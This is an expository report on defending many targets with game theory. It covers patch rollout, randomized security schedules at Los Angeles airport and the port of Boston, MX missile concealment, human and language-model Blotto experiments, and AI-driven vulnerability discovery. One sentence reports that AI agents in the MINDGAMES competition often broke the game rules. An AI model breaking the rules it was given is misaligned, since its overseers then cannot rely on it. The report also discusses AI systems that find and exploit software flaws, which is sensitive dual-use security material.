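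Even when one fix works everywhere, installing it at each site takes work that grows with the number of sites. Suppose a fix takes 1,000 hours to develop and one hour to install at each site. Protecting a thousand sites takes 2,000 hours, while protecting a million takes 1,001,000, nearly all of it spent on installation. If the attacker needs only one exploit, the required resource ratio again grows almost in proportion to the number of sites. Automatic updates help because they reduce the installation time per site to almost nothing.

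How many sites must install a fix depends on the defender's goal. If 99% of a thousand sites install it, ten remain open. That may be acceptable if the defender's total loss is the sum of the losses at each site, but the defence is certain to fail if every site is essential and the attacker can find the open ones. For a 95% chance that all thousand sites have the fix, each site's chance of missing it must be no more than about 1 in 19,500, assuming these chances are independent.

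Some installations can't be updated. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs on old home routers, storage devices and office equipment, whose owners may not know it is there. Sanabria considers these devices low-risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them, so the practical defence for many is to keep them off the open internet.

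## Should a defender reveal or conceal where it is strong?

A defender should usually hide where its forces are today, but it can often publish the probabilities behind its schedule without weakening its defense. A strong defender may also gain by revealing its total resources, since this may deter attackers. Concealment helps most when an attacker has to strike every possible location to be sure of hitting the few that matter, but that advantage can disappear if the attacker can easily scan the locations first.

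### Three kinds of secret

A defender may try to hide its total resources, the probabilities it uses to place them, or where it actually places them on a given day. Suppose an airport has two terminals and one dog team that searches for bombs. The airport would lose 100 from a successful attack on the main terminal and 50 from one on the small terminal, and the attacker gains whatever the airport loses. An attack on the terminal where the team is working always fails.

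The airport should send the team to the main terminal two days in three, chosen at random. An attack there then succeeds one time in three, and an attack on the small terminal succeeds two times in three, so the average loss is 33.3 either way. Publishing these probabilities does not help the attacker, because the expected damage is the same at both terminals. But if the attacker could see where the team was each day, it would always strike the other terminal, and the average loss would double to 66.7. The airport would then do better to keep the team at the main terminal permanently and lose 50.

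Publishing the probabilities helps the attacker unless they are optimal for the defender. If the airport divided the team's days equally across the terminals, an attacker who knew this would choose the main terminal and gain 50 on average, while one who picked a terminal at random would gain only 37.5.

A defender with many targets can place some units publicly and keep the rest secret. Paarporn and Marden give a formula for this in the General Lotto game, where budgets only have to hold on average. The table shows the results for a defender with 400 units against an attacker with 100, with the public units divided in proportion to the targets' values.

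| Public units | Secret units | Average share of value lost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 400 | 12.5% |
| 200 | 200 | 13.4% |
| 300 | 100 | 15.0% |
| 400 | 0 | 25.0% |

Hiding a quarter of the force gives the defender about four-fifths of the benefit of hiding all of it. A defender with visible, fixed barriers may therefore need only a modest number of unpredictable patrols.

### Committing to a random schedule

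In a Stackelberg security game, the defender first commits to a mixed strategy. The attacker studies it, perhaps by watching patrols for several weeks, and then chooses whether and where to attack without knowing that day's allocation.

Committing first can help the defender. Suppose a harbour can pay 10 to run a patrol on any day. A patrol stops any attack, while an attack on a day without one costs the harbour 100. The attacker gains 10 from a successful attack and loses 40 if caught.

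If both sides choose at the same time, in equilibrium the harbour patrols on 20% of days, which leaves the attacker indifferent between attacking and not attacking. The attacker attacks on 10% of days, which leaves the harbour indifferent between patrolling and not patrolling. The harbour's average cost is 10 a day. If the harbour instead commits to patrolling on 21% of days and the attacker knows this, the attacker expects to lose by attacking, so it doesn't attack. The harbour then pays only for the patrols, an average of 2.1 a day.

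The harbour has to keep patrolling after the attacks stop, even though cancelling patrols would save money, because an attacker who expected it to cancel them would come back. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) gives an abstract example of the same effect, in which committing to a coin toss raises the first player's payoff from 3 to 4.5.

### Los Angeles airport and the port of Boston

Police at Los Angeles International Airport used to set up one road checkpoint a day and move it in a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who watched long enough could predict where it would be. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program that chooses checkpoints at random but favours the more important roads, and in November they extended it to dog patrols. Pita, Jain and colleagues explain in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that the program allows for several types of attacker,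 from terrorists to petty criminals, and that the police can override its schedules.

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes several tests of ARMOR. In the program's own model of the airport, three dog teams following its schedule protected the terminals better than six teams placed uniformly at random. However, this comparison relies on the same estimates of targets' values and assumptions about attackers that produced the schedule.

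The researchers also paid volunteers to play a game in which they tried to steal treasure from pirates. Some volunteers knew exactly how likely the pirates were to guard each place, and others knew nothing about the defence. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform random ones in every version of the game. This result gives some support for publishing the probabilities, although volunteers in a laboratory may not behave like terrorists.

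The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. But there is no comparable month without the program, and a larger budget had also let the police run several checkpoints at once. As Taylor and colleagues point out, nobody can directly count the attacks that security prevented. They saw no harm in the wide press coverage of ARMOR, since its schedules are designed on the assumption that attackers have studied them.

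The US Coast Guard has used a similar program, PROTECT, to schedule patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. An early version treated every target as a separate stop, and the Coast Guard disliked it because it seemed to micromanage the boat crews. The designers then grouped nearby targets into areas. PROTECT also assumes that attackers make mistakes, so they are more likely to choose better targets but don't always do so. In simulations, this made its schedules more robust to errors in the model than schedules designed for a perfectly rational attacker.

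An and colleagues compared PROTECT's schedules with schedules made by people, and a team of mock attackers examined the patrols before and after the Coast Guard began using PROTECT. The Coast Guard judged the deployment a success. These tests can show whether patrols have become harder to predict, but not how many real attackers they deter.

### Revealing total strength

A defender who wants to deter attackers can announce how many targets it guards without saying which. Suppose there are a hundred sites, and an attacker gains 100 from a success at any of them but loses 150 if a guard catches it. With 41 guarded sites, an attack at random has an expected gain of

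$$0.59\times100-0.41\times150=-2.5,$$

so the attacker stays at home. If it could see the guards, it would strike one of the other 59 sites. If it didn't know there were any guards, it would attack and succeed 59% of the time.

In general, if the attacker gains g from a success and loses c from a failure, the defender has to guard slightly more than g/(g + c) of the sites. The number of guards still grows in proportion to the number of sites, but the defender needs far fewer when c is large relative to g. If the attacker loses nothing by failing, as with many automated attacks, every site needs a guard.

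Most research on Blotto games assumes each side knows the other's budget, as *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty* (2021) notes. *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (Paarporn and Brown, 2022) studies an attacker who is unsure of the defender's budget and must decide how many units to buy. Suppose the targets are worth 100 in total and each attacking unit costs 1. Against a stronger defender with D units, each attacking unit gains 100/(2D) on average, so attacking isn't worth the cost if D is above 50.

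The result changes sharply at that threshold. An attacker that knows the defender has 49 units buys about 49.5 and takes half the value, but one that knows the defender has 51 buys none. So if the attacker believes a defender with 51 units is slightly weaker than it is, the defender can nearly double what it keeps by proving its strength.

The best policy may include some bluffing. Suppose the defender has 60 units with probability 1/4 and 40 otherwise. If it always tells the truth, it keeps everything in the first case and about 45% in the second, for an average of 59%. It does better if it claims 60 whenever it has 60 and also a third of the time when it has 40. Half of its claims to have 60 are then true, so an attacker who hears one expects 50 units on average, which is just enough to deter an attack. This raises the defender's average to about 72%.

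The attacker has to know how often the defender bluffs, and the defender has to stick to that rate. A weak defender would like to claim strength every time, but then the attacker would learn nothing from the claim.

### What the attacker's troops know

In *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence*, Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn (2026) study a two-target game in which an attacking commander's troops refuse to go if they think their risk of capture is higher than they will accept. Each defender can capture one attacker, and a target falls if any attacker gets through.

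Suppose 40 defenders guard two targets against 100 attackers and can capture at most 40% of them. If the attackers will accept a 30% risk of capture, they may all refuse to attack when they know only the average risk across both targets. If each also knows which target they are going to, those sent to a weakly guarded one may go ahead. In this case, the extra information can only hurt the defender.

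If the attackers will accept a risk of 50%, the average risk never deters them. The defender can then benefit from letting them see local conditions, since attackers headed for a strongly guarded target may refuse. Mott and colleagues prove that the defender should conceal local conditions when the risk attackers will accept is below the ratio of defenders to attackers, which is 40% in this example, and reveal them when it is equal or higher.

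No such simple rule holds when troops know only the probabilities that both commanders use. Knowing only these probabilities, rather than the average risk on the day, can favour the defender when each side has two troops and the attacker when each has three. For some levels of acceptable risk, the game has no equilibrium.

### Announcing where forces will be

A defender can sometimes gain by publicly committing forces to a particular target. In *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021), one player makes a binding commitment, and the opponent either matches it and takes the target, or gives the target up. The two sides then fight over the remaining targets.

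Suppose the defender has 400 units, the attacker has 100, and one target holds 40% of the total value. The defender can make that target safe by committing slightly more than 100 units to it, which leaves nearly 300 for the rest. Its average loss then falls from 12.5% of the total value to 10%. If the value were instead split equally among ten targets, securing one of them this way would raise the average loss to 15%, because the defender would be using a quarter of its forces to protect a tenth of the value.

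When both sides agree on what each target is worth, the weaker side never gains from such a commitment. The stronger side gains only by committing more than its opponent's whole budget to a sufficiently valuable target. If it has R times the opponent's resources, and R is at least 2, the target must be worth more than 1/R of the total value. This result somewhat favors the defender, because the attacker's budget is a hard limit at the announced target but only an average elsewhere. An attacker who could save up for one large assault might still take the target.

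Announcements can also divert an attacker. If the two sides have different priorities, even a weaker player may gain by committing forces to a target that matters more to it than to its opponent, since the opponent is more likely to give that target up. Chandan, Paarporn and Marden (2020) find in *When showing your hand pays off* that announcements can also help when two players face the same opponent on separate fronts. In a related game that Paarporn and Marden describe, a player can gain by surrendering a target, though never by throwing away resources. Surrendering a target can help because the opponent then moves forces to the other front.

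### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

In the late 1970s, the US Air Force worried that Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos. It planned to hide 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, mostly in Utah and Nevada. The Soviet Union would know roughly how many missiles there were but not which shelters held them.

Concealment means the attacker, rather than the defender, has to cover many targets. If each warhead destroys one shelter, an attacker who knows where the 200 missiles are can destroy them all with 200 warheads. An attacker who doesn't know must hit all 4,600 shelters to be sure of destroying every missile, which takes 23 times as many warheads. With 2,300 warheads, that attacker would destroy only half the missiles on average.

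*MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that 4,600 shelters would be too few if the Soviet Union kept adding warheads. If the trend at the time continued, the United States would need about 350 missiles and 8,250 shelters by 1990. Construction would take so long that the United States would have to choose the number of shelters before it knew how many warheads the Soviet Union was building.

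The Air Force could get more protection from the same shelters by hiding missile defences in them. If an interceptor shot down the first warhead aimed at each MX, the Soviet Union would have to aim two at every shelter, since it wouldn't know which ones were defended. About 200 successful interceptions would therefore force it to use another 4,600 warheads. But the defence units would have to look just like the missiles and the decoys, and keep working while nuclear weapons exploded nearby. The United States would also have to amend or leave the treaty that limited missile defences.

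The plan depended on keeping the locations secret for years. OTA called this a new technology and thought that doubts might remain even after successful tests. According to GAO's *The MX Weapon System*, a report by Congress's auditors, some measures under consideration could have restricted public access to the area. To comply with arms control agreements, the Air Force also had to let the Soviet Union check the number of missiles without revealing where they were. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* describes a panel that the Reagan administration set up in March 1981 to review the plan. The United States never built the shelters.

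### Seeing the attacker in time

Information about the attacker can also reduce the force a defender needs. The earlier results on mobile reserves assumed that the defender always knows where the attacker is. In *Path Defense in Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Games (dDAB) with Limited Information*, Chen, Ferguson and colleagues (2022) study a defender that can see only a short way. The defender must hold every point on the shortest route between two places, such as a supply road, while the attacker can approach through the surrounding network. The defender still moves first on each turn.

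| Distance the defender can see from the route, in steps | R needed for 23 points | R needed for 1,000 points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 23 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 15 | 600 |
| 2 | 11 | 429 |
| 5 | 6 | 231 |
| 10 | 3 | 132 |

These are the smallest ratios that are enough on every network. A defender who can't see beyond the route gets no warning and has to garrison every point against the attacker's whole force.

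Because the route is the shortest one, an attacker just off it can threaten only points within a stretch of three. The defender can block that attacker with three neighbouring groups, each as large as the whole attacking force. If it sees the attacker k steps away, the three groups have time to shift up to k points in either direction, so they can protect a stretch of 2k + 3 points. On a long route, the required advantage is therefore about

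$$R\approx\frac{3n}{2k+3}.$$

If the defender's range of sight is fixed, R still grows in proportion to n. To hold a route of any length with R = 3, the defender must see about half the route's length in every direction. Better sensors may be cheaper than more guards, but only up to that range.

### When scanning is cheap

Attackers can use sensors too, and even an unreliable one can undo much of the concealment. Suppose a Soviet sensor had correctly classified 90% of the MX shelters. It would have flagged 180 of the 200 shelters with missiles and 440 of the 4,400 without. The Soviet Union could then have destroyed 180 missiles with 620 warheads, one for each flagged shelter, instead of the 4,140 it would have needed on average without the sensor. A second, independent sensor of the same quality would have narrowed the flagged shelters to 162 with missiles and 44 without.

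On the internet, a program can check a machine for a known flaw with almost no effort. Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 machines are missing a fix. An attacker who can check 20 machines by hand has about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the ten. A program that checks all 1,000 finds every one, so the company can no longer rely on having too many machines to search.

Decoys can still help if touching one alerts the defender. If half the machines in a large network are decoys, an intruder who tries ten at random has about a one-in-1,000 chance of avoiding them all. But detection matters less to an attacker outside the network who loses nothing by starting again from another address.

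Random schedules also lose their value if the attacker can discover each new allocation long before it changes again. If a company chooses new machines to monitor closely each week and an attacker can identify them within an hour, the attacker can know the allocation for most of the week.

Losing this secrecy does limited damage in an auction contest with additive losses. A defender with at least the attacker's resources can spread its forces in proportion to value, and at worst its average loss roughly doubles. A weakest-link defence can lose much more. In the earlier example with ten targets and 960 units against 100, the attacker had a one-in-ten chance of guessing which target had only 60 units. If the attacker can scan all ten first, it succeeds every time.

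## How do people and language models allocate in practice?

In experiments, people play much as the theory predicts. Weaker players abandon some targets, stronger players usually cover them all, and both win about as often as predicted. But people also repeat earlier choices, favour round numbers and usually spend too much when they set their own budgets. An attacker who learned these habits could do much more damage than the equilibrium results suggest. Language models from 2025 chose numbers even more predictably than people did.

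### Eight boxes and unequal budgets

In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta had 128 students at Purdue University divide tokens among eight boxes of equal value. In each pair, the stronger player had 200 tokens and the weaker had 120. Every student played 15 rounds of auction contests and 15 of lottery contests, saw the opponent's allocation after each round, and earned about $25 in all.

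The stronger players won very close to the predicted share of boxes. In auction contests they won 71%, compared with a predicted 70%, and in lottery contests they won 64%, compared with a predicted 62.5%.

The allocations also mostly matched the theory. In auction contests, stronger players generally sent something to every box, while weaker players often left some empty. Only 0.5% of the amounts were above 50 tokens, the most that either side sends to a box in equilibrium. But both sides chose very small or fairly large amounts more often than predicted. In lottery contests, most players stayed near the even split, though with a lot of variation, and those who strayed further from it won fewer boxes. The 2009 paper claimed support for "all major theoretical predictions". The journal version, *An experimental investigation of Colonel Blotto games* (Modak Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta,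 2013), claimed support only for the "main qualitative predictions", which fits the data better.

Half of the students met a randomly chosen opponent each round, and the rest kept the same opponent throughout. With changing opponents, the stronger players in auction contests left the amount in a box unchanged about half the time. Players also tended to send more to a box they had just won. Repeating an allocation didn't hurt a player, because the next opponent couldn't tell which earlier moves were that player's.

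Against a fixed opponent, both weaker and stronger players put the same amount in a box twice in a row only about 20% of the time. That is close to what randomising would produce for the weaker players, who should leave each box empty 40% of the time and so leave the same box empty twice in a row 16% of the time. The stronger players should almost never repeat an exact amount, so they were too predictable. Players who varied their allocations more won more boxes, up to a point.

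Players also favoured the boxes on the left of the screen. In auction contests, the stronger players put an average of 26.2 tokens in the first box and 22.3 in the last, and this bias didn't fade with practice.

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2009 experiment by Avrahami and Kareev on how weaker players can keep a chance of winning. Players with smaller budgets tended to concentrate on some targets and leave others empty. This works best against an opponent who spreads resources too evenly, as many people do. In *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012), players had equal budgets, and each divided 24 units among eight targets. In theory, every amount from zero to six should have been equally common, but most people sent between two and four units to each target, and many sent exactly three.

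Suppose the stronger player in the Purdue game also spread its tokens evenly, with 25 in every box. A weaker player who put 15 in each box would win nothing, but one who put 30 in each of four boxes would win half of all the boxes, compared with 30% in equilibrium.

### Four targets that must all hold

Kovenock and colleagues tested a weakest-link defence of four targets with 96 students. Both sides chose how much to spend and paid for every token they used. The defender won 200 tokens for holding all four targets, and the attacker won 40 or 80 for breaching any one. Half the students played auction contests and half played lottery contests, with 20 rounds at each of the attacker's two prize values. The table lists each predicted figure before the actual one.

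| Contest | Attacker's value | Defender's tokens per target | Attacker's tokens per target | Breach probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Auction | 40 | 20.0 / 24.4 | 4.0 / 4.4 | 40% / 33% |
| Auction | 80 | 15.6 / 15.8 | 6.3 / 7.7 | 69% / 68% |
| Lottery | 40 | 16.1 / 19.4 | 3.2 / 4.4 | 52% / 51% |
| Lottery | 80 | 13.1 / 19.3 | 5.3 / 7.8 | 74% / 68% |

In auction contests, attackers should never strike more than one target. Students playing as attackers kept to this in 89% of rounds when a breach was worth 40 and 81% when it was worth 80. When a breach was worth 40, defenders covered all four targets about 90% of the time. When it was worth 80, they should in theory have covered all four 62.5% of the time and none otherwise. They covered all four 62% of the time and none 30% of the time. They rarely covered only some of the targets, which would have left the others open to attack.

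The theory predicted behavior less well in lottery contests, where attackers should strike all four targets. They did so only 28% of the time, and struck just one almost 45% of the time. Striking just one earns less. Suppose a breach is worth 40 tokens and the defender posts the predicted 16.1 at each target. The best attack on a single target uses about 9 tokens, succeeds 37% of the time and earns 5.4 tokens on average. Sending 3.2 tokens to each of the four targets succeeds 52% of the time and earns 7.8.

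Kovenock and colleagues suggest that attackers may have focused on needing only one success. Striking all four targets was the most profitable choice against the defenders they actually faced, so attackers who struck fewer weren't exploiting the defenders' mistakes. The defenders gained little from the attackers' error. When a breach was worth 40, attackers still succeeded 51% of the time, partly because they spent more than predicted.

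Overspending was most expensive for defenders in lottery contests against the stronger attacker. They spent 47% more than predicted and lost an average of 14 tokens a round, though they would have lost nothing by leaving every target undefended. Earlier contest experiments also found overspending, which researchers have attributed to mistakes or the pleasure of winning. Players in the Purdue game had fixed budgets and could not overspend, which may be why its results were so close to the theory.

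Baba also ran an experiment comparing simultaneous and sequential attacks. In the simultaneous game, attackers concentrated on one target 30% of the time, and defenders spent nothing 11% of the time. In the sequential game, both sides spent more on the first battle than on the second, contrary to the theory. In the earlier example with two targets and stakes of 100 on each side, the attacker should spend about 14 on the first battle and 25 on the second, and the defender about 5 and then 25. A defender who spends heavily on the first battle has less reason to worry about an early loss, but overspends because winning that battle only lets the defender fight the second.

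Baba concludes that most of the players' irrational behaviour was a rational response to their opponents' irrationality. That may be true of those games, but it doesn't explain the single-target attacks that Kovenock and colleagues saw.

### One plan against thousands of others

Arad and Rubinstein ran online tournaments with 6,533 people: 4,605 students in game theory classes and 1,928 readers of the Israeli business newspaper *Calcalist*. Each person divided 120 troops among six battlefields once and used that allocation against every other player in the tournament. A tie counted as a loss for both sides. The only prize was public recognition for the top three.

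There are about 250 million possible allocations, too many for anyone to compare. Arad and Rubinstein argue that people decide on one feature at a time, such as how many battlefields to reinforce, whether to use round numbers, and which positions to favour. The most obvious plan is to send 20 troops to each battlefield. A player who expects this can send 24 to each of five battlefields and win all five. A player who expects that response can send 30 to each of four. The same reasoning applies to the last digit, since 31 beats 30.

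Response times fit this account. Students who chose the even split took a median of 113 seconds, and those who reinforced four battlefields took a median of 192 seconds. The *Calcalist* readers had first played a simpler game in which this kind of step-by-step reasoning is easier to recognise. Those who used it there were more likely to reinforce four or five battlefields in the Blotto game.

The same allocation, 2-31-31-31-23-2, won both tournaments. It took an average of 3.83 of the six battlefields against the students' allocations and 3.77 against the readers'. The 31s beat the many people who had sent 30. The 2s beat anyone who had sent one unit or none, and they were at the two ends, which people most often left empty. Among the students, 22% left the last battlefield empty and 11% left the third empty, so a single unit was twice as likely to win the last battlefield as the third. The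 even split, which about 11% of people chose, took an average of 2.33 battlefields among the students and 2.09 among the readers.

Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski (2024), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, found an equilibrium in which every number of troops from 0 to 40 is equally likely at each battlefield. Each player then wins an average of 2.93 battlefields. The winning allocation would also have averaged 2.93 against an opponent who randomised this way. Against real players it won about 0.9 more, or 15% of all the battlefields, because of their habits. It did almost equally well against two separate groups, which suggests that an attacker could learn these habits from one group of defenders and use them against another.

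Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski also show that any allocation with at most 40 troops at each battlefield, including the even split, can be part of some equilibrium. Choosing the even split is a mistake only if a player does it so often that opponents can count on it. Sending all 120 troops to one battlefield, as 4.7% of the students did, is never part of an equilibrium in this game.

### Language models against people

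Dagaev and colleagues tested 26 language models from autumn 2025 or earlier in similar tournaments. Each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever won more states won the match. In the largest tournament, 207 allocations by people and 207 by language models all competed against one another, and people took the top ten places.

Since every match was worth one point in total, the published scores also reveal how the average person did.

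| Entrant | Average points, out of 413 |
|---|---:|
| Best human entry | 357 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 294 |
| Grok 4 | 291 |
| GPT-5 | 277 |
| o3 | 268 |
| Average human entry | 238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 178 |
| Average model entry | 175 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 |

In the paper, people as a group outperformed the models, but the four best models clearly beat the average person. Weak models accounted for much of the gap.

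The models used a narrow set of numbers. About 43% of their amounts ended in 1, compared with 18.5% of people's. One likely reason is that 11 is close to an even share of 100 trips among nine states. Only one state received more than 11 trips, as in a nearly even split, in 27% of the models' entries and 7% of people's. An opponent who expects eight 11s and a 12 can win at least seven states by sending 12 trips to each of eight states and 4 to the ninth.

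The most successful people concentrated on about five states but still sent a few trips to the others. The winner of the first two tournaments chose 4-13-3-17-21-3-21-5-13. In a 1990 tournament with ten battlefields, the winner alternated between 17 and 3. Small forces like these use few resources and win any target the opponent leaves empty, though they would not stop a concentrated attack.

Each model had to submit a single allocation in a fixed format, with no practice rounds or feedback, so the results reflect its first answer rather than the best plan it could find with tools. A model that could run code could compute an equilibrium with one of the fast methods and draw its allocation at random from it. Dagaev and colleagues also note that other prompts or repeated play might change the results.

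Two other projects have had language models play each other. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference in which AI agents played 9,319 multi-round Blotto games. The organisers considered the Blotto rankings fairly reliable, but across the competition's four games they found that agents often broke the rules and that the best agents depended on structure their designers had built around the model.

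Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issue*, had two copies of the same small model play each other in different languages, with the same rules and numbers. Across three models and six games, Blotto showed the largest average gap between a model's best and worst languages. For Qwen3-4B, the gap was equivalent to winning 87% of games in its best language and 13% in its worst. Some of the gap may come from badly formatted answers, since a model that failed to correct an invalid move lost the game. Still, a test in English could greatly overstate how well a small model would allocate resources in Hebrew.

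### What habits would cost a real defender

None of the experiments closely resembles the defence of a power grid or a company's network. The stakes were small, most players were students, there were ten targets at most, and the players knew the rules and what each target was worth. The tendency of weaker players to concentrate on a few targets seems the most likely to carry over to real defence, since it appeared in several experiments. The amounts people spent are a poorer guide, because a security manager who has to justify a budget may be less inclined to overspend than a student with tokens.

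Real attackers may also have much longer to study a single defender. The Purdue game with 200 tokens against 120 illustrates how much that could hurt the defender. Suppose the attacker saw that the stronger player's last allocation was (10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40).

| Stronger player's habit in an auction contest | Boxes lost on average, out of 8 | Share lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (equilibrium play) | 2.4 | 30% |
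| Favouring the left as much as the students did | 2.6 | 33% |
| Leaving each box unchanged half the time | 3.7 | 46% |
| Always repeating the allocation | 5.0 | 63% |

The bias towards the left does little harm, because the amounts still vary from round to round. Repeating the same allocation does far more harm, because the attacker can send slightly more than the defender to each of the five weakest boxes and win them all. A player who uses a fixed allocation would do better with 25 tokens in every box, which limits the loss to four boxes. The third row assumes that whenever the amount in a box changes, every new amount from 0 to 50 is equally likely.

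Habits are even more dangerous in a weakest-link defence. In the earlier example with ten essential targets and 960 units against 100, the attacker had a one-in-ten chance of guessing which target was weak. Suppose the defender keeps the same weak target half the time and otherwise picks one at random from all ten. An attacker who knows which target was weak last time can strike it and succeed 55% of the time.

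## How well do AI systems defend many targets now?

AI systems can find software flaws much faster than people can fix them, so most of the flaws they find stay unfixed for weeks or months. By 2 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software and knew of released fixes for 629. One fix can protect many targets, but only those where someone installs it. Small firms and poorly funded utilities are likely to be among the last to install fixes.

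### Who got access first

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before attackers had similar tools. It held the model back from general release because it didn't yet have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announcement named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

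IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as limiting the model to a few major technology companies, which fits the named partners. But about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined in June, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

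Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The roughly 200 participants were at most about 0.1% of that number. However, many of the new partners supply software to others, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Giving these suppliers access first follows the logic of a shared defence. In October, Anthropic moved the participants into a broader programme that has three levels of access and accepts applications from other security teams.

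### From found to fixed

In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The update gave no total for the flaws they had fixed.

More is known about open-source software, because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for it. These are the figures for 2 November.

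| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

The reported flaws are spread over 680 projects. Anthropic reported 3,225 of these flaws to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false alarms.

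Anthropic blames the first big drop in the table on a shortage of people to check the findings. The size of the last drop depends partly on who owns the code. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Companies can fix their own code faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses a publicly available model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks.

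Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher account in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). He excluded duplicates and withdrawn entries from Anthropic's public ledger of findings, and of the 5,276 that remained, 217 were fixed. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries but marked only 15 as fixed. The two totals of fixes, 217 and 629, probably differ because the two sides count differently. On either count, more than 85% of the reported flaws were still open.

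False alarms add to the maintainers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were confirmed low-severity flaws.

More reports don't help maintainers who are already working at full capacity. Suppose a team can fix 20 flaws a month and receives 100 reports, ten of them serious. If it receives 200 reports, it still fixes 20. But if someone tells it which ten are serious, it can fix all of those within the month.

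### How much did the new model add?

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). The review combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. On these benchmarks combined, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

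The gain in *finding* flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws that came to light was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But spending on the search had probably also risen sharply, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which several AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

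If money was the main limit on finding flaws, defenders could use cheaper models to extend the search to many neglected programs. The improvement in exploiting flaws lets defenders prove that a flaw is real by producing a working exploit, but it also lets attackers use a flaw sooner after they learn of it. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, defenders would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

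### The AI Cyber Challenge

Systems that also write the fixes could do some of this work for maintainers. DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, tested seven of them in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 (86%) and fixed 43 (68%). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a fix.

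The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and fixed 11 of them. CyberScoop reported that all 11 were in Java programs and that the systems fixed none of the six flaws in C programs. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later put the totals at 25 real flaws and 12 fixes.

DARPA gave an average cost of about $152 per task. This isn't the cost of fixing a flaw, because a successful task could also be a proof that a flaw exists or a correct judgement on someone else's bug report, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they fixed. A single system would probably have cost less per flaw, because the teams often worked on the same flaws.

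Reliability accounted for most of the gap between the teams' scores. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space to build, which may be why two of the leading systems stalled. Other systems missed easy flaws because a project had an unusual setup. A single standard technique could find about half of the planted flaws, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied standard techniques to every project would have finished in the top three. A defender of many organisations faces the same difficulty, since each has its own mix of old and new software.

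Some of the fixes were also wrong. A fix could stop a program from crashing, for example, without removing the flaw that caused the crash. Even systems with high accuracy got 16% to 21% of their fixes wrong, and two simpler AI tools that the researchers tested got 38% to 46% wrong even though the fixes passed all the automatic checks. Suppose one fix in five is wrong, independently of the others, and a system has ten flaws that could each bring it down. The chance that all ten fixes are right is only about 11%. The harm is much smaller if losses add up instead, because on average only two of the ten flaws stay open.

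One team submitted no wrong fixes, probably in part because it checked each fix strictly. It earned less than a third as many points for fixing flaws as the winner, although technical failures also lowered its score.

### Organisations that are slow to update

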